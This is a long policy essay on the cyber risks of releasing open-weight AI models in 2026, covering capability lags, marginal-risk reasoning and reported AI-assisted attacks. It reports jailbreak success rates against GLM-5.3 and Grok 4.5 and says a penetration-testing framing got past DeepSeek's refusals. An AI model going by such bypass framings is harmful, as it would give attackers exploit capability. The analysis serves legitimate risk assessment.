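Z.ai deliberately gave GLM-5.3 some of its hacking ability by having it practise finding flaws, but the company also wrote in its documentation that the model's abilities had developed faster than expected. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces the scores from that documentation. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to build attacks, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

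Z.ai had announced those same scores two weeks earlier, as 吕 (2026) reported at the time in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*. The published scores show no sign that Z.ai made the model worse at hacking during the delay, but it may have reprinted the old ones. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, mentions two additional weeks of safety evaluation, and a licence that requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. It mentions no change to the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release.

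The delay may still have helped by giving people time to repair software. 吕 reports that Z.ai and more than ten security teams had used its models since GLM-5.2 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and had begun submitting them to Chinese vulnerability databases so that maintainers could fix them. But two weeks is a short time to repair and update widely used software, and the delay helps only with flaws that have already been found.

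### What defenders lose

Removing a skill from a model removes it for everyone. A security team checking old code for flaws needs much the same ability as a criminal looking for a way in, and often has to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. Moonshot made a similar point in favour of open release, giving the example of teams that audit legacy code which rarely gets a security review.

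Refusals are less of an obstacle to defenders who have the weights. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face respond to a break-in, it could turn to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had removed the relevant skills from that model, Hugging Face would have needed another one. Filtering is attractive because attackers can't easily restore the missing skills, but defenders who need those skills can't easily restore them either.

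The developer of a closed model can partly avoid this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could filter the model's training data and give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing information. Their models could use supplied information well, which helps here, although it is a weakness in an open model. A developer that publishes its weights can't make the same distinction between users, because anyone who obtains the database can connect it to a downloaded copy.

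How much useful ability a model loses through filtering also depends on the subject, and the case for filtering is much stronger in biology than in hacking. Few people need a general-purpose model to know the details of enhancing a pathogen, and filtering them out did no measurable damage to other abilities in *Deep Ignorance*. Far more people need help securing software, and Moonshot's removal left the model able to build a working attack for four flaws in five.

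## How much risk an open release adds

An open-weight model that can build attacks, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, doesn't necessarily add much danger, because attackers may already have equally good tools. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. For illustration, suppose a serious attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and the chance of one this year is 4% without the release and 5% with it. The expected harm is then 40 units without the release and 50 with it, so the marginal risk is 10 units. If the release helped defenders more than attackers, the marginal risk would be negative.

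How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on what people could use if the developer kept the weights private. A model that explains laboratory methods may give a novice much more help than a search engine, but no more than an open model released a month earlier. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called this added risk, or marginal risk, the critical question about open models and found little evidence on it.

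### Six steps for assessing a threat

A few months later, many of the same researchers published a method for answering that question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment of a threat into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk already exists without open models.
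3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm beyond what those defences can handle.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers applied the steps to two threats. For the automated search for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used automatic tools for this long before language models, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. For altered sexual images of real people who had not consented, they judged the risk considerable. People had long been able to make such pictures with image-editing software, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and users could fine-tune a model to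 depict a particular person. Many of these models ran on a phone or a laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

The 2024 conclusion about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open models can now build working attacks as well as look for flaws, so someone would have to repeat the assessment to know the marginal risk today.

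Few studies assess this added risk thoroughly. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps, they found six incomplete. Stanford's HAI institute, which published a summary of the work, calls one MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with a web search. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still said that most evaluations lack such a systematic comparison.

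The risk an open release adds also depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58, so an open model of equal ability adds less risk than it would if every comparable closed model were well defended.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were more cautious, arguing in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders, because flaws are easy to fix and the fixes are easy to distribute. They expected the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models improved, partly because flaws in a model take longer to fix and the fixes are harder to distribute.

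The two papers disagree mainly about what to do when evidence is scarce. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers, but they still wanted a rigorous risk assessment before any open release. Kapoor and colleagues thought nobody had measured how much risk open models added, and they mainly called for more research. They also warned that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and leaves out dangers that nobody has yet thought of. Leaving out unforeseen dangers matters more for a model well ahead of anything already public than for one that matches its predecessors.

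### The argument that others will release it anyway

Seger and colleagues list several things that decide whether a publication favours attackers or defenders. One is "counterfactual possession", how likely each side would be to get the same knowledge without the publication. This idea is the root of a common argument for releasing a model: others will soon match it, so the release adds little risk. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

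1. If this developer keeps its weights private, another will soon publish a model with the same dangerous abilities.
2. Attackers could use the other model just as easily.
3. Releasing this model would not make the next one arrive sooner or make it more capable.
4. Attackers could do little extra harm by having these abilities a few months early.

How soon a substitute would come depends on who releases the model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, when it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and the UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Z.ai's lead over other open models had lasted about six weeks. That was probably too short for Moonshot to have built K3 on what it learned from GLM-5.2, so attackers would have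 had a better model by the end of July even if Z.ai had not released GLM-5.2. But if a closed lab published its best model, it might be many months before anyone else published an equal one.

A substitute also has to be as easy to run as the new model. If an existing open model needs 64 accelerators and a new one with the same skills fits on a single rented machine, releasing the new one lets many more people use those skills.

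Suppose a developer could openly release a model now, and an equally capable open model would arrive in five months anyway. Each month, attackers would use the released model to do 4 units of harm, and defenders would use it to prevent 1. (These numbers are invented too.) Releasing it now adds 5 × (4 − 1) = 15 units of harm. If no equal model ever arrived and the monthly figures stayed the same for five years, releasing it would add 180 units. The rival's arrival in five months therefore cuts the added harm by more than nine tenths. But a mistake about when the rival will arrive can change the estimate a lot. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives in five months and a 20% chance that it takes two years, the expected added harm is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 72 = 26.4 units, about three quarters more than before.

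The example also assumes that a month of access does the same harm whenever it comes. Early months may be much worse, because defenders have not yet repaired the flaws that the model can find. Suppose a closed model of the same ability is already on sale and defenders are using it to make repairs. As they do, the harm attackers could do with an open copy falls from 10 units in the first month to 8, 6, 4 and then 2, where it stays. Releasing the open model now adds 30 units of harm over the five months, or 25 after subtracting the defensive benefit. Using the later rate of 2 a month would give a net estimate of only 5. So the fourth premise can fail even when a rival is five months away.

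Judging releases one at a time also hides how much risk they add in total. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, which then looks less dangerous than it would have before. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against earlier open models, and once gpt-oss was public, other developers could judge their own models against it. This comparison is correct for a single decision, since withholding a new model doesn't withdraw the old ones. To show the total increase, a developer can also compare its model with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

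Small additions can also sum to a large one. If *R*₀ is the expected harm before any release and *R*ₙ the expected harm after *n* releases, the marginal risks *R*₁ − *R*₀, *R*₂ − *R*₁ and so on add up to *R*ₙ − *R*₀. Ten releases that each add 2 units of expected harm add 20 in total. A defender of open release can answer that benefits add up too, so ten releases that each do more good than harm also do more good than harm together. This is a good answer if developers compare the benefit with the harm each time. It doesn't support a rule that any addition below some size is acceptable, because ten developers can follow that rule and produce a total that none of them would have accepted.

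Calculating the risk that a release adds no longer works when developers count each other's future releases as part of the baseline. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models, and releasing either one would do 100 units of harm. Each lab expects the other to publish, concludes that its own release adds nothing, and publishes. The harm is 100, although each lab calculated that it was adding zero. Both predictions were correct, but only because both labs acted on them. If each had expected the other to hold back, both might have held back.

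The usual reply is that the argument holds for everyone else as long as one developer would publish regardless. There probably is one, since capable open-weight developers are competing in both China and the United States. Developers have shown some restraint in 2026, but they still published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay and Kimi K3.1 Pro after partly removing its hacking skills. Seger and colleagues propose common standards for release, with governments enforcing safety measures where the stakes are high enough. Such standards would weaken the argument only if they bound the developer most eager to publish.

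### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models matters for any closed lab considering a release. Published estimates for 2026 range from about three to ten months.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag comes from these two results. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was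 five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the leading closed model of its time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag, it takes the best open-weight model so far on each day in a period and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples and treats the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. It then averages the lags over all the days. Later in 2026, it also measured the lag on an index of cyber tests alone, as its *Open-weight models* reports.

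CAISI scores models much as school exams are scored. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ*−*δ*)). It finds the values that best fit the results, then identifies the first American model to reach the same ability. The table compares the estimates. CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 are the time between its release and that of the matching American model.

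| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in several fields | 6 months |
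| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.2 on agent tasks | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 to nearly 7 months, partly because models are not equally good at everything. Lags tend to be longer on long tasks than on short ones. Estimates vary most for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that users comparing answers on the site Arena preferred K3 to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for designing web pages, which would mean no lag. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI had K3 try to build attacks from 41 browser flaws. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.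 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, since closed models often refuse to build attacks and so leave rivals fewer examples to copy, but nobody has shown it.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends heavily on whether the developer could see the test beforehand. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old, while CAISI found it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI scored it at 90%, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found the same pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Some of this difference may come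 from faulty hosting, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, which may set them up badly. Most of it probably comes from developers training for the public tests, so the longer estimates are likely closer to the actual gap on real work.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when two models are level. Epoch AI says its estimate would rise from four months to six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI's average also includes days long after an open release, when the lag has had time to grow, while AISI measured each open model's lag on its release date.

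These differences make it hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking. SemiAnalysis found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model but only 4.8 to match Claude Opus 4.5, and it says the lag is halving with each generation. But there have been only three generations, and Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly over the past year. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking doesn't show that the lag AISI measured has widened again, because the two organizations used different tests.

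A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out the same month. That lead means about 14 times the odds. But a weaker model may be enough for an attacker if attempts are cheap. K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten tries. If each try has a one-in-ten chance and the tries are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time. AISI estimates that a full run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. Unlike The Last Ones, real networks have alarms and people watching them, so repeated failures would be riskier for a real attacker.

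### Closed models that nobody can buy

Most of these estimates leave out the time between the end of a closed model's training and its release. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis assumes, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable. An open model that matched Fable five months after Fable's release would then be almost nine months behind what Anthropic had built. Open developers also need time between training and release, so the gap in development may be smaller than that.

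The estimates describe levels of ability that open models have already matched, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones. AISI gives this warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose advances in hacking in April 2026 were among the largest it had ever measured. K3 was well short of that level in July. A month later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI may have set up the benchmark differently, but the scores suggest that an open model nearly matched one of April's advances within five months, at least on this test. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, again by Z.ai's figures. But on Epoch AI's broader set of cyber tests, it was still 6 to 7 months behind.

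### What defenders can do during the lag

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. They have to find the flaws that the new model can find, report them to the software's maintainers, wait for a fix, and get users to install it. If nobody does this work, the lag only postpones the harm. If the lag is five months, and it takes two months to find the serious flaws, one to write the fixes and one to distribute them, users have a month left to install them.

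A lab can give defenders more time to prepare by letting them use a model it hasn't put on sale. Three months of early access would turn five months of preparation into eight. If the lab keeps the model to itself, its extra lead gives defenders at most a warning.

Defenders seem to have used the time they had in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared. But disclosing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have the fix, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive them in an update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed one click from the victim. Now that an open model can do this, a longer lag won't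 protect users between the publication of a fix and the update, so software makers have to shorten that interval themselves.

Some organisations fix security flaws much more slowly than software makers do. In The Next Web's account of the dispute over open models, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities, replies that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both can be right, because a software company may release a repair to everyone at once while a hospital takes months to install it. The average lag matters less to the hospital than whether it has installed the repair by the time the open model arrives.

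## What happened in 2026 as open models became able to hack

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic and others warned of serious trouble if criminals got a similar model. Since the end of August, anyone has been able to download a model that comes close to Mythos Preview on some tests, so events in the rest of the year can partly show whether those warnings were right.

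### What people predicted in April

Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and wrote that the fallout for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought it would give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and predicted "chaos". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models and thought the warnings exaggerated, collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He called it a "total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed labs could do in his first response to Mythos, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

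None of the warnings included a date or an amount of damage, so anyone checking them has to choose the thresholds. Anthropic's claim about spread would look wrong if no comparable model had become public within about a year. "Disaster" should mean something much worse than a bad year for cybercrime, such as attacks that shut down a country's hospitals or banks for days. A rise in ordinary break-ins would not count, because Lambert expected that too.

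The test is also imperfect because the warnings were about Mythos becoming widely available in April, when software makers had repaired few of the flaws it could find. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 almost five months later, after defenders had used their head start. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations, and that by late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, including one that was 27 years old. If little went wrong in the autumn, the warnings may have been exaggerated or the head start may have worked.

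### From GLM-5.2 to "Black October"

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Within ten days, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor, and that few criminals had the skill to greatly expand their operations with AI. Uren (2026) argued the same week that open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. This was premature, since UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models older than Mythos.

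Criminals soon needed less skill to hack. In July, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX has a language model carry it out. In August, attackers began using it without permission. That month, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

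Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious users could do, though it says the model would also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the contrast between their models, but Epoch AI also met no refusals when it used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

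In October, so many critical flaws in widely used software came to light that people began calling the month "Black October". The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws that month. These disclosures were partly good news, because people have to find flaws before they can fix them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws.

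A series of large outages in the United States followed in mid-November, affecting Microsoft 365, several big banks and, for some hours, flights across the country. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting them to ARTEX, and officials had not blamed cyberattacks or AI. The rush to install security patches may have been partly responsible. If so, the outages resulted partly from AI finding flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them, and they shouldn't be counted as attacks.

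### What officials reported

Three weeks after that cautious statement, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems. None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The two statements seem to conflict, perhaps because attackers were mostly exploiting weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years rather than flaws that AI had just uncovered.

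The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others attacked a backup service sold by the software company ConnectWise, which gave them a way into the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that ARTEX was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned more broadly of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, with targets including governments and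 police forces.

ARTEX's developer took the program down on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to spread (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 installations on the public internet. A developer who tried to withdraw published model weights would have the same problem.

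### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX has no model of its own and can run on closed models such as Claude and GPT or on open ones, so an attack that used ARTEX didn't necessarily use an open-weight model. But the FBI has evidence from ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, where Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI says this is because they are capable and fairly cheap, and show no visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

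| Type of model | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Mostly open-weight | Attacker-controlled ARTEX installations examined for the FBI's alert |
| Open models and resold access, in unknown proportions | The rise the NCSC has seen since September |
| Unclear | The South Korean, ConnectWise and European Commission breaches, the attack on Taiwan's government, and the campaigns in the FBI's December warning |

Even the first row doesn't show how many attacks closed release would have prevented. Some attackers may have used DeepSeek's models through a paid service rather than downloading them. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private but sold the same cheap service with the same weak safeguards, many of these attacks would probably have happened anyway, although open weights do make bans easier to evade.

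The attackers also didn't need the best open model. The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and its researcher Eric Loui says older models work well enough for many of them. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found a way in. The NCSC thinks tools like ARTEX give a typical attacker no new abilities, but make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. But DeepSeek's Flash models are not necessarily weak, since V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test of building attacks.

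The rise began within weeks of both ARTEX's spread and GLM-5.3's release, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more. The FBI's evidence suggests that the combination of an easy tool and a cheap model caused it. If so, the lag between the best closed and open models doesn't reliably predict when ordinary cybercrime will increase, because a model can be good enough for months before someone makes it easy to use.

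### Two experiments on Firefox

The clearest evidence of what GLM-5.3 itself can do is an Epoch AI experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The experiment used Firefox fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet shipped. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox releases came out, between 17 September and 26 October. The model produced a working attack on all six, for about $1,000 each and within 48 hours.

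The $1,000 covers only the computing for each attack once everything was ready, so an attacker who already had the necessary setup would pay about that much. Including preparation and early trials, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each release it compromised. It spent about as much again trying to compromise Google's Chrome browser and failed, but it doesn't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models. It also makes no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

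Anthropic had published similar results with a closed model, Mythos Preview, less than five months earlier. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two. On 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public, Mythos Preview again built eight working attacks, at about $2,000 each, while the other models built none.

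These results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, because the tests differed. Anthropic counted how many individual fixes its model could exploit, while Epoch AI needed only one successful attack for each release. Anthropic also tested an isolated component of Firefox, while Epoch AI attacked the whole browser. But both models could do work that had previously taken scarce experts weeks. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview for this work, but nobody can limit who uses GLM-5.3 for it.

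### Was Lambert right?

Before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that even if Mythos had become open-weight by accident in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but that it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

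The October disclosures made Lambert less confident. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast of 25 October, he and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models and cybersecurity. Five days later, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He thought he should have defined "fine" more carefully, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a new period of instability. He now expected an expensive change in how the software industry works, which "fine" might understate to people who hadn't expected any turbulence.

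Some critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster, but Wiblin's words show that at least one prominent person had. A better objection is that GLM-5.3's first month was a poor guide to what Mythos would have done in April. Attackers need time to adopt a model. The NCSC later reported that attacks had been rising since September, while Lambert still saw little change. More importantly, in April defenders had not yet found the 10,000 flaws, and nobody knows how many of them attackers would have found first.

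By early December, the warning that hacking ability would spread had clearly come true. Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" has been partly right. Lambert thinks the chaos has so far been confined to people who run large digital services, but breaches since he wrote suggest a somewhat wider problem. No published evidence yet shows a "disaster", meaning attacks that shut down essential services across a country. This lack of evidence counts against the strongest predictions about GLM-5.3, but much less against the decision to restrict Mythos in April.

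### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 when it was broken into is a good example for supporters of open models. AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong* that the case clearly showed open models make defence easier. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that an organisation can run open systems privately, decide what its AI agents may access, and inspect what they did.

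A closed lab could also avoid refusing defenders' requests by approving them in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity. This doesn't help a company that first needs such a model during an attack, but restricted access has helped defenders a great deal. Glasswing's members reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in about seven weeks, while Z.ai claimed just over 1,000 for its GLM models by mid-August. The size and budgets of Glasswing's members probably explain some of this difference, and the two groups may have judged severity differently.

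Defenders gain only if they can install a fix before someone attacks. Once a fix is public, attackers can use it to build an attack, and users are exposed from when that attack is ready until they install the fix. Xiao and colleagues found that Firefox fixes typically took 19 days after becoming public to reach a release. When attackers needed 30 days to build an attack, users who updated promptly were safe. If attackers need two days, as Epoch AI's results suggest, those users are exposed for 17 days. Mozilla now releases updates weekly, which cuts the exposure to about five days.

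Mozilla's faster releases don't help a hospital that takes 120 days to update a medical device, and its exposure rises from 90 days to 118. SaferAI's Papadatos replied to Hugging Face that ransomware gangs adapt faster than hospitals can. *The dual use gap* argues that an attacker can use one method against many weak targets, while small organisations and local governments may never receive the tools that would protect them.

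The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. Automated attacks are currently easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the undergrowth that made it so dangerous. On this view, organisations that replace their neglected systems will end up safer. Even if that is right, later improvements won't undo the harm to the people whose data the South Korean attackers stole.

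### How much this says about biology

Hacking in 2026 is a poor guide to biological misuse. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but nobody can do that for people. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* describes human bodies as a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Vaccines and better detection of outbreaks help, but they usually take far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. A lag of a few months therefore helps defenders much less in biology than in software.

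On the other hand, biological attacks are harder to carry out because they require materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, while the attacker in Argentina needed only a computer and a few instructions. An open model may remove only one of several obstacles. The same forum post warns against giving terrorists too much weight and suggests that a more central danger is a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people.

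The experience with refusals in hacking probably applies to biology too. People who want to misuse a model will look for a cheap one that doesn't refuse, and GLM-5.3 shows that a developer may publish a capable model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. This makes it more important to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data.

A few quiet months are also much weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking. Hackers attack all the time, so the NCSC could notice a change within weeks, but catastrophic biological attacks would be rare even if open models had made them much more likely. If one now happened every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in any six months would still be about 95%, so six months without one would hardly distinguish that world from a safe one. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock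 and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty by studying in advance how such an attack might come about. Its nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, are easier to check than the warnings of April 2026.

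## How the value from a model is divided

An AI model can create a lot of value but earn its developer very little. According to Mozilla figures that Krikorian quotes, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money. One reason may be that people use open models for less valuable work. Competition probably matters too, because any company with enough computers can offer the same open model, so nobody can charge much for it.

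Economists divide the value created by a sale, called the total surplus, into the user's surplus and the developer's profit. The user's surplus is the most the user would have paid minus the price, and the developer's profit is the price minus the cost. If a user pays $4 for an answer that is worth $10 to them and costs $1 to produce, the user's surplus is $6 and the developer's profit is $3, for a total surplus of $9. A different price would divide the $9 differently without changing the total, as long as the user still bought the answer. Value capture is the developer's share of the total surplus, here one third. A rent is profit above the normal return on an investment of the same risk. It usually lasts only while something stops competitors from offering the same thing.

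Users' surplus from AI seems to be far larger than what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered American adults money to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The average amount they would accept was $124.50 in March 2026, or about $172 billion a year for 115 million adult users. The median was $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the total. These amounts are surplus after the price, because people who give up a product also stop paying for it. According to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), two of the same researchers estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, against American revenue of about $7 billion for four leading AI companies.

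These estimates measure the value of having any chatbot, but a lab's prices depend on the much smaller value of having its model instead of the next best one.

### Why inventors often keep little

The best-known explanation of why inventors fail to profit from their inventions is the economist David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the British company EMI, which developed the CT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while later entrants kept making money.

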